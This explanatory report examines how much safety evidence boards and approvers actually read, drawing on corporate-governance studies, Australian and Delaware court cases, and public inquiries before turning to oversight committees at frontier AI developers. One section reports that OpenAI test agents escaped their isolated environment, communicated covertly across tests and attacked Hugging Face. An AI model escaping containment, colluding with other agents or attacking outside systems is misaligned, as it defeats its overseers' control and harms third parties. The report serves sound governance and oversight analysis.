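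To deal with this, Masulis and Zhang left out distractions at major customers and suppliers, and repeated the analysis without recession years. They also looked separately at illnesses and awards, which have nothing to do with how another company is performing. For these, the effects on profit and value were about as large as in the full data but less statistically certain, perhaps because there were few cases. Distraction had no significant effect among outside directors who had ties to the company and so were not independent, which suggests that the attention of independent directors matters in particular.

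The size of the effect on value is still hard to believe. The average company in the sample had $7.2 billion in assets. At the typical ratio of 1.69, a fall of 2 per cent would cost it about $240 million. A directorship takes roughly 250 to 300 hours a year, so even if one director were distracted for all of them, each lost hour would cost the company around $1 million. Some of the fall probably has another cause. The direction is more credible, because Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, also found that distracted directors attended fewer meetings and that their companies lost value. They measured distraction by sudden changes in unrelated industries where the directors had other board seats.

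These findings count against the strongest version of the theory that boards cannot monitor, because directors' attention appears to have some value. But they fit well with a weaker version, in which boards can monitor but are limited by how much information they can process. If that is right, distraction should do the most harm at companies where directors have the most to process. Masulis and Zhang found that it reduced value more at companies that outsiders find hard to understand, such as those with many lines of business.

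None of these studies measured injuries, deaths or accidents, and a board that is good for shareholders is not always good for safety. In Masulis and Zhang's data, operating expenses rose relative to the size of the business when more directors were distracted. This suggests that attentive directors keep costs down, but the data do not show whether they cut waste or maintenance. Renjie and Verwijmeren found that managers became less active when directors were distracted, which could mean fewer risky projects or slower repairs to faulty equipment.

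The finding most likely to apply to safety is that experienced directors' attention matters most. If the only director who understands chemical plants is ill in the month before a restart, the others may read every page and still miss the significance of a failed test. The attendance record would show one absence, and total reading time would hardly change.

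## What courts and accident inquiries found about unread or buried evidence

An approver who misses a serious risk may never have received the evidence, may not have read it, or may have read it and asked no questions. Surveys and experiments can rarely show which of these happened, but courts and inquiries often can. In most of the well-known cases, more time to read the board pack would not have been enough to catch the risk.

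### Centro and the duty to read

In September 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian owner of shopping centres, approved the accounts of two linked groups of companies. The accounts listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that one group had given after the financial year ended.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that all seven directors had breached their duty of care, although he considered them intelligent, experienced and conscientious. Directors could let others prepare the accounts, but the law required each director to approve them, so each had to read and understand them. The directors already knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have. Middleton thought that anyone who read the accounts carefully with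 that knowledge would easily have noticed the omissions.

Centro's directors argued that the information about borrowings had been lost in a very large board pack. Justice Middleton replied that "a board can control the information it receives", and that directors who receive a lot may need to take longer over it. But he accepted that volume might be an excuse with less significant documents, according to *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz.

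This exception limits how far Centro applies to safety evidence. Company law requires directors to approve the accounts, but has no general rule requiring them to approve the test report on a relief valve, and few directors would have knowledge of their own to check it against. It is unclear whether a director who skips an appendix containing a failed test breaches the duty in Centro, even though the failure may be far more dangerous than a misclassified loan.

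### What reached the board of Star Entertainment

Fifteen years later, a second case dealt with evidence that was in an appendix or missing altogether. Star Entertainment ran casinos, and some of its biggest customers were junket operators, businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers. In 2022 ASIC sued 11 of Star's directors and executives over the risk that criminals were laundering money through the casinos. AICD's *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), a statement by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, calls this the first case against a board over how it oversaw non-financial risk.

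The non-executive directors approved higher credit limits for two junket operators, Mr Qin in November 2017 and Suncity in February 2018. ASIC argued that, when making these decisions, they should have asked whether Star ought to deal with the operators at all. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision*, another law firm's account, describes the information the directors received about the risks.

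| Evidence that existed | What the non-executive directors received |
|---|---|
| A report that Chinese authorities had reportedly detained Qin in 2012 over alleged money laundering | The report itself, in an appendix to a paper in a 235-page pack. The paper did not mention it |
| Reports by the accountancy firm KPMG in May 2018 on weak checks on junkets | A summary that left out the weaknesses |
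| Large and suspicious cash dealings in Suncity's private gaming room | A long paper in 2019 with a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" |
| A 2019 report linking Suncity to criminal enterprises | Nothing from the general counsel, who had a copy |

A director who read every page would have found the report on Qin and might have wondered about the "concerns", but would not have learned what KPMG had found, because managers had left it out of the summary. Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, had also removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper that a member of her team had written.

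Even the report on Qin came too late to inform the board's decision on his credit limit. The board approved the limit in November, a director then asked for the report, and it appeared in the December 2017 pack. Directors who read it carefully could still have reopened the question.

### Why the court cleared the non-executive directors

In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided on 5 March 2026, Justice Lee condemned oversized board packs as "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps", Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports. Directors had received some papers only moments before the day's meetings began. Relying on the Centro case, Lee rejected the directors' argument that they could not reasonably be expected to read hundreds of pages in full. However, he dismissed every claim against the seven non-executive directors.

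These conclusions are compatible because a director who fails to read a paper is not automatically liable for what follows. ASIC had to prove that a reasonable director who knew what these directors knew or should have known would have taken the steps it listed, such as ending Star's dealings with a junket. Lee thought ASIC had exaggerated how serious some threats appeared at the time, and that some of the steps were more drastic than a reasonable director would have taken. He also suspected hindsight bias in parts of its case.

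Australian law also lets directors rely on managers' information without checking it, until they learn something that would make a prudent director suspicious. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, which quotes the judgment at length, explains that Lee applied this settled rule. Star's directors had some reasons for confidence. In 2016 an independent report for the casino regulator had found Star's controls on junkets adequate, and a review by AUSTRAC, the national anti-money-laundering agency, had gone well in 2017. Managers had also told the directors that KPMG's recommendations were being dealt with.

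ASIC weakened its case by suing the executives and the board together. It argued that the executives had withheld information from the board, which made it hard to argue that the board should have acted on that information. *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* (Furness, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee distinguished a failure of management from a failure of the board.

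The non-executive directors did not give evidence, so no lawyer could ask them which pages they had read. Lee had to rely mainly on minutes and e-mails, and parts of what happened at the meetings remained unclear. The case therefore establishes only that ASIC failed to prove its claims against the directors, not how much of their packs they read.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee stressed that he had not approved of how Star's board worked, and repeated that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds. The minutes recorded little sustained questioning, and one director's attempt to examine how Star assessed credit was an exception. The minutes may have left some questions out, but the directors chose not to fill the gaps.

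The outcome in Star may discourage directors from asking questions. Directors who ask few questions will receive few warnings, and the law lets them trust their managers if they have had no warning. The rule also covers what directors should have known, which gives some protection against deliberate ignorance. But a regulator has to prove what the directors would have learned if they had been more careful, and Star shows how difficult that is.

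### The executives who had the evidence

Lee upheld four of ASIC's seven claims against the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and all three against Martin (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Both had information about serious risks and did not pass it on to the board. Bekier said that he had relied on assurances from others. Martin said that raising such matters with the board was the chief executive's job, and that she did not read e-mails she was only copied on.

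That last argument, about unread evidence, failed. Furness and colleagues report that the court treated some forwarded documents as enough to show that the recipient knew their contents, or at least had a duty to read them and act, even if the covering message said only "FYI". Executives therefore seem to face a stricter rule than non-executive directors, who may expect a manager to point out what is important.

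Star's customers were paying for gambling with China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and Star had misled National Australia Bank about it. ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) puts the total obtained with the cards between 2013 and 2019 at more than A$900 million. Lee found that Bekier was also at fault here, because once he knew of a warning letter from the bank, he should have asked for all of Star's communications with it. This is one of the few rulings to hold that a senior approver should go back to source material, and it applies only after a specific warning.

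On 17 June 2026 Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Lee fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. They must also pay 45 per cent of ASIC's costs, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial and accepted smaller penalties. The larger was A$180,000 and an 18-month ban.

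Both executives appealed in July 2026. Martin disputes the finding that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board (Neilson, 2026, *Casino's lawyer challenges money laundering findings*). Bekier's 11 grounds include a challenge to the finding that he should have asked for the bank correspondence, and the appeal court may overturn that finding. In August Martin obtained a stay of her fine pending her appeal (Mondaq, *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*). ASIC has said it will not appeal over the non-executive directors.

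The penalties give executives a strong reason to tell the board about serious risks. They may also make board packs longer, because a nervous executive can send everything to avoid being accused of withholding evidence. AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes Lee comparing the modern pack to "an electronic publishing project", which partly serves to protect the people who prepare it from criticism.

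### What the judge said about AI

Nobody at Star had used AI to read board papers, so Lee's remarks about it are guidance and did not affect the result. He thought it naive to deny that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings, which fits the surveys in which somewhat under a third had used it to summarise papers. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, and suggested that open and principled use of new technology might relieve some of the overload.

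He objected to private, unregulated use of AI. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that he wanted boards to discuss its use and adopt formal policies. He also warned that AI should not excuse sending directors undisciplined papers. A director's duty remains personal, and technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

It is less clear whether a director may read an AI summary and then open only the parts of the board pack that seem important. Mallesons and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer both take Lee to mean that directors must still read the papers themselves. But Lee also wrote that how directors read and examine board material might change, provided they analyse and understand what managers give them. This wording leaves some room for selective reading, and a court may have to settle the question when a director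 relies on a summary that omits something important.

A better summary would have helped Star's directors only a little. An AI tool might well have found the report on Qin, around page 200 of a 235-page pack, but it could not have found KPMG's criticisms in a paper that didn't contain them.

### Delaware and the duty to have a system

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, applies a rule named after the 1996 Caremark case. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored it. Carelessness alone is not enough, whereas in Australia directors can be liable for failing to do what a reasonable director would have done.

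The leading case on safety is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It arose from a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food, at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and a shareholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision and allowed the case to continue.

Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was essential to its business. Yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Managers saw warning signs before the outbreak but did not pass them on, and the minutes contained no regular discussion of food safety, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019). The Delaware Supreme Court held that if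 a board has made no effort to stay informed about a critical compliance issue, one can infer that it did not act in good faith, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly set aside meeting time for it until after the second crash. Managers reported on safety when they chose to, often in connection with production or publicity. The court let the claim against the directors proceed. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

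Neither court measured the time directors spent on safety or tested the allegations at a trial. At this early stage, judges assume the shareholders' factual claims are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. Blue Bell's sparse minutes therefore helped the shareholders, because the judges could infer that the board had not discussed food safety. In Australia, sparse minutes helped Star's directors instead, because ASIC had to prove at trial what they had known and failed to do.

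The Delaware test is also easy to satisfy on paper. A board with a safety committee, a quarterly agenda item and a procedure for reporting problems has made an effort, even if its members only skim what they receive. Marchand gives boards a good reason to put safety on the agenda, but much less reason to read the papers.

### Inquiries into Nimrod, Mid Staffordshire and Iraq

Public inquiries can examine how evidence was prepared as well as how the final approvers used it, because they are not limited to a plaintiff's claims. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a set of documents meant to show with evidence that it was safe to fly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser.

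*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems had left over 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it presented the work as complete. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft accepted the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports.

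More reading would probably have prevented this approval, since the unfinished analysis was a large part of the work and the readers were specialists, but the length of the documents made that less likely. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general as too long, repetitive and hard to understand, and recommended shorter ones that concentrate on the main risks. A long safety case can reassure people who haven't read it, because they assume from its length that the analysis is thorough.

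Between 2005 and 2009, some patients at Stafford Hospital in England went without food, water or basic hygiene, and directors responded badly to warnings. The *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013), by the lawyer Robert Francis, concluded that the hospital's board did not listen enough to patients and staff and concentrated on finances, national targets and winning more independence from government. When published figures in 2007 showed an unusually high death rate, the hospital's leaders looked mainly for errors in how staff had recorded the data. Checking the data was reasonable, but the death rate was also a reason to check how staff were treating patients. More time in board meetings would not have helped directors who had already settled on a harmless explanation.

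The clearest example of unread evidence comes from politics. In October 2002 the United States Senate voted to authorise war with Iraq, about ten days after receiving a classified intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons. The estimate was 92 pages long, with a five-page summary. Priest (2004) reported in the Washington Post that, according to congressional aides who looked after the copies, no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. Senators had to go to a secure room to read the estimate and could not bring their staff.

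Reading the whole estimate at 30 pages an hour would have taken about three hours, so most senators could have found the time. The inconvenience and the short summary probably discouraged them more than the length did. The aides' count may miss some readers, and senators also received briefings on the same subject.

Reading all 92 pages would have given senators more detail on where the intelligence agencies disagreed. But the estimate summarised reports from many sources, and in 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of its main judgements were overstated or lacked support in those reports. A senator who read every page would still have relied on the same faulty analysis for much of the evidence. Bob Graham, who chaired the committee at the time of the vote, read the estimate and voted against the war, but he had seen much other intelligence and might have voted the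 same way without reading the estimate.

### Which failure was most important in each case

Most of these cases involve several failures, so classifying them is partly a matter of judgement. "Too little time" here means that the approvers did not spend enough time reading, whether or not they could have found more time.

| Case | Main failure | Would more reading have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Centro | Unasked questions | Yes, if directors had compared the accounts with what they knew |
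| Star's non-executive directors | Withheld evidence, with some buried in appendices | Only a little |
| Blue Bell | Withheld evidence and unasked questions | No, since little on food safety reached the board |
| Boeing | Unasked questions | Probably not |
| Nimrod | Buried evidence | Yes |
| Mid Staffordshire | Unasked questions | Probably not |
| Iraq estimate | Too little time | Partly, since the estimate was itself unreliable |

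The remedies also differ. A shorter paper that puts the worst news first deals with buried evidence. An independent route to the board, such as a safety officer who reports to its chair, makes evidence harder to withhold. Unasked questions are harder to fix, because a director needs enough knowledge to recognise a weak answer and enough independence to say so.

These seven cases cannot show how common each failure is or whether it makes disasters more likely. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 boards receive packs that are too long, and that one board in 100 has a disaster whatever the length of its pack. Ten boards will have disasters, and inquiries will find that about eight of them received overlong packs, although the packs caused none of the disasters.

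The cases also overrepresent failures that leave written traces. Investigators can compare a draft board paper with the final version and see what an executive removed, as they did at Star. A director who skips page 180 leaves no such record, and can later say truthfully that the pack arrived late or that nobody mentioned the problem. Hurried reading may therefore be much more common than it appears from the court cases.

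## Who approves frontier AI systems and how much evidence they face

Executives at the companies that build the most capable AI systems generally decide what to train and release, with advice from the staff who run the safety tests. At some companies, a board committee or a group of outside trustees also reviews the decision. The best-known of these groups is the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Two state attorneys general included the committee's powers in the terms under which they allowed OpenAI to restructure, and its chair has testified about it in court. But OpenAI has not disclosed how often or for how many hours the committee meets, or how long its members have to read the evidence before a release.

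### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards, one for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board but oversees safety in both organisations.

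OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes how safety evidence reaches the committee. A preparedness team measures dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, then assesses the risks and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The committee oversees major releases and can delay them.

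The first of these steps may have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

OpenAI now reviews a model's safety at least twice before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when OpenAI's own staff use it for their work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the directors look at every model or only some.

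### Who sits on the committee

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff, among them the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four directors as members, not including Altman. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, joined in September 2026. The committee now has five members, unless OpenAI has made an unannounced change.

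| Member | Other work or background |
|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and adviser to the US government |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony |

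The change in 2024 made the committee more independent but removed the people who knew the tests best. Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers and could probably follow raw test results without much help, but both have other jobs, as does D'Angelo. On the boards that Masulis and Zhang studied, distraction did the most harm when it affected directors with relevant experience. If OpenAI's committee is similar, a busy month for Kolter or Christiano could weaken it more than another member's absence.

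The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined both boards, but the Foundation's account is more reliable because the Foundation made the appointment.

According to a footnote to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal applies to his work "as a Senior Technical Advisor" at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests frontier models. Nothing in the announcement limits what he may read or decide on the committee.

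### What the committee can do

According to OpenAI's 2024 description, the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the committee more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that want stronger oversight of OpenAI, reports that under these agreements the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release if necessary. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers.

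The wording of that contract matters because a right of approval is stronger than a power to delay. A company that needs the committee's consent has to bring every release to the directors. If the committee can only object, a release goes ahead unless the directors hear about it in time and find a reason to stop it.

Former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis testified in a 2026 trial over the company's conversion to a for-profit that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who brought the case. ChatGPT was released before the committee existed.

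The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from the same trial. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Under oath in May 2026, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice. He added that members had delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before their final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

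This is active oversight, and sworn testimony is better evidence of it than brief minutes. The testimony also suggests that the committee does a final review of at least some models. But in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say how many releases the committee had reviewed. Two formal delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had reviewed ten releases, but less so if it had reviewed a hundred. It is also unclear what data the members asked for, or whether they read source material or another summary.

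Directors may never get to make some of the most important decisions. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not meet the company's safety requirements. The head of safety systems explained the decision publicly. If staff or executives had already decided to withhold the model, the committee had no release to block.

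The committee gets most of its information from the people whose decisions it oversees. The company's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behave after release. ASIC found the same dependence in Australian finance. OpenAI's directors also meet representatives of the safety and security teams. Such meetings might have helped at a company like Star, where executives kept warnings from the board, but only if staff felt free to disagree with their managers.

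### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its own rules for dangerous capabilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they shared the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. The company did not need the consent of the board or the trust.

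Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. The rewrite may have changed who receives what and when, so the 2024 arrangement shows only how Anthropic has divided the work in the past.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a "corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The framework gave several internal councils as examples of such bodies and did not mention the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. These councils may well have more time and expertise than a part-time board, but their members work for the company that wants to release the model.

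Neither of these documents set a minimum time for reading the evidence.

### Published documents and the material behind them

Published safety documents are already long. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the previous model's card. It covered a single release but was about half as long as the average board pack.

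Developers condense these documents further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, begins with a numbered list of the most important things to know. The first item is that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An approver can read that item in a few seconds but needs much more time to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

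The source material can be far longer than any of these documents. In the summer of 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates frontier AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the findings, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack consisted of more than 17,000 actions over one weekend.

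That is an average of 58 messages and files per agent. At ten to a page, the full set would fill 7,000 pages, 58 times the length of Anthropic's 120-page card. The true length could be very different, since one message may be a single line and one file may be hundreds of pages. But no plausible assumption would make the set as short as a board pack, and it covers one incident rather than all the tests on a model.

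Even specialists needed time to condense this material into something readable. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The outside investigation and OpenAI's technical report appeared five weeks later, on 26 August.

The amount of evidence is likely to grow. OpenAI wrote in November that it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses in which they can use tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. More monitoring should catch more problems, but it also produces more alerts and records for someone to read, sort and summarise. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, the kind of document that Haddon-Cave criticised after the Nimrod fire for being too long and hard to understand. It has not disclosed how long its own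 are.

### Warnings that staff handled themselves

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, each short enough to describe in a sentence, so their length does not explain why the company failed to prevent it. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's statements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate tests communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance |
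| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible |

OpenAI has said only that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation, and nobody has disclosed whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. More reading time would not have helped the directors if staff told them nothing. If staff did tell them, they may have had a warning and not asked enough about it, as happened in several of the court cases.

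The speed of these decisions also makes board oversight difficult. OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days after the server crashed. A part-time committee could hardly have studied the crash in that time, and it would be impractical to ask directors to approve every restart of a test. Engineers and their managers probably decided whether the work was safe enough to continue. The directors could have settled in advance which events staff had to report to them, but it isn't known whether they did.

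Some of this account depends on how critics read the evidence. Not For Private Gain was written by people who campaign for stricter control of OpenAI. One of them, Nathan Calvin, received a subpoena from the company during its dispute with Musk. They conclude that the attack was foreseeable. The dates partly support them, but hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were.

### How often approvers have to decide

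OpenAI introduced new GPT-6 models three times in nine weeks in the autumn of 2026. Israel National News gives an approximate date for the second introduction, and OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its announcements, gives the date of the third.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Time since the previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Not counted |
| Late September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | About three weeks |
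| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | About six weeks |

The company also considered GPT-6.1 Astra in this period and held it back. A quarterly committee would have had at most one regular meeting in those nine weeks, and a monthly committee two or three. Either committee would probably have needed extra meetings or had to review some models between meetings.

The number of launches may exaggerate the directors' workload. Company leadership briefs the committee on "major" releases, and OpenAI has not defined the term. GPT-6 Sol and Luna may have shared much of their safety evidence with Astra, in which case the directors needed to read only what was different. On the other hand, the number of launches leaves out internal reviews before a model's release and decisions about training. OpenAI reported in September that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face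 and restarted a large run on 28 August. It did not say in that account whether the committee had approved the restart.

The committee also has a very broad subject. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, the theft of models and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A director who understands the evidence on one of these may need a lot of help with another.

OpenAI had not defined in advance what would count as adequate safeguards for Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and contains no safeguards for models that reach the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. It classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework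 by the time of the classification, although the company had announced in August that it would.

A director with a written standard can ask for evidence that each requirement has been met. Without one, the director also has to judge whether managers have chosen the right safeguards, which takes more knowledge and probably more time.

### What is public about approvers' time

Almost everything needed to compare OpenAI's committee with the boards in earlier studies is missing.

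| Question | What OpenAI or its directors have disclosed |
|---|---|
| How many times a year does the committee meet? | Nothing |
| How long are its meetings? | Nothing |
| How many pages do members receive? | Nothing |
| How long before a decision do they receive them? | Nothing |
| How many hours do members spend reading? | Nothing |
| How often has it intervened? | Two formal requests for a delay by May 2026, and other delays after requests for information |

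The committee's first task in 2024 was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. This is the only period of its work with a published length, and the figure does not measure the hours anyone spent on the review. Around that time, the members also reviewed the safety assessment of a model called o1, but did not disclose how long that took.

Kolter said nothing because the proceedings are confidential, which is a good reason to withhold some of this information. Meeting minutes might reveal security weaknesses, and directors may speak more freely in private. Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of meetings or the length of a board pack. El Camino Health publishes the time allotted to each agenda item, and ASIC reported risk committees' hours without revealing what each firm had discussed.

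US officials can have access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before its release under a voluntary arrangement, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Altman has confirmed that they reviewed Astra. The White House has not published the rules. The 30-day limit applies to access, so the officials may have spent much less time on the evidence.

Staff could make up for some of the directors' lack of time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

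The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced. The company has agreed to provide the Foundation with staff and resources, but the contract is not public. The company's safety teams, who know the models best, can also prepare papers and answer questions, but they work for the executives whose decisions the committee is supposed to check.

The public record is no better for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies from 2024 and 2025 describe steps and responsibilities but not how many hours executives, directors, trustees or council members spend on the evidence.

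### What the law asks of boards

The most specific duties apply only to OpenAI. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. For example, the directors may not skip a safety test to avoid losing profit from a delayed launch.

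Under other terms of the restructuring, the committee's chair may sit only on the Foundation's board, but can observe the company's board meetings and, according to O'Brien, see the information that board gets about safety decisions. A second director had to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. The company must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs and publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. Not For Private Gain lists no term that sets a number of hours or requires directors to read particular documents.

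OpenAI Group is also subject to Delaware company law, and so to the rule that courts applied in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. The Safety and Security Committee and the regular reports it receives would probably count as the good-faith effort the rule requires.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they govern their safety work. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The duty falls on the company, so the law does not make a director personally responsible for reading safety evidence.

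OpenAI responded with a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower than the older Preparedness Framework, saying that it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient and that it applies largely to models used outside the company. If that reading is correct, OpenAI could change who judges the safeguards without breaking the framework that California can enforce. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

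OpenAI wrote the same framework to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, is more explicit about boards than the Californian law. Companies that sign it agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks at board level, for example to a risk committee, and to give those responsible enough staff, money and access to information, but the companies decide how much time is enough.

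President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court could penalise a company for giving its committee very little to read.

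## How much an approver can read before a decision

The number of pages an approver can read before a decision is their reading rate multiplied by the hours they have. Dividing that number by the pack's length in pages gives the share of the pack they can read.

pages read = hours available × pages per hour

share read = pages read ÷ pages supplied

At Board Intelligence's rate of 30 pages an hour, a director who spends three to four hours on a board pack reads 90 to 120 pages, or 41 to 55 per cent of the average 220-page pack.

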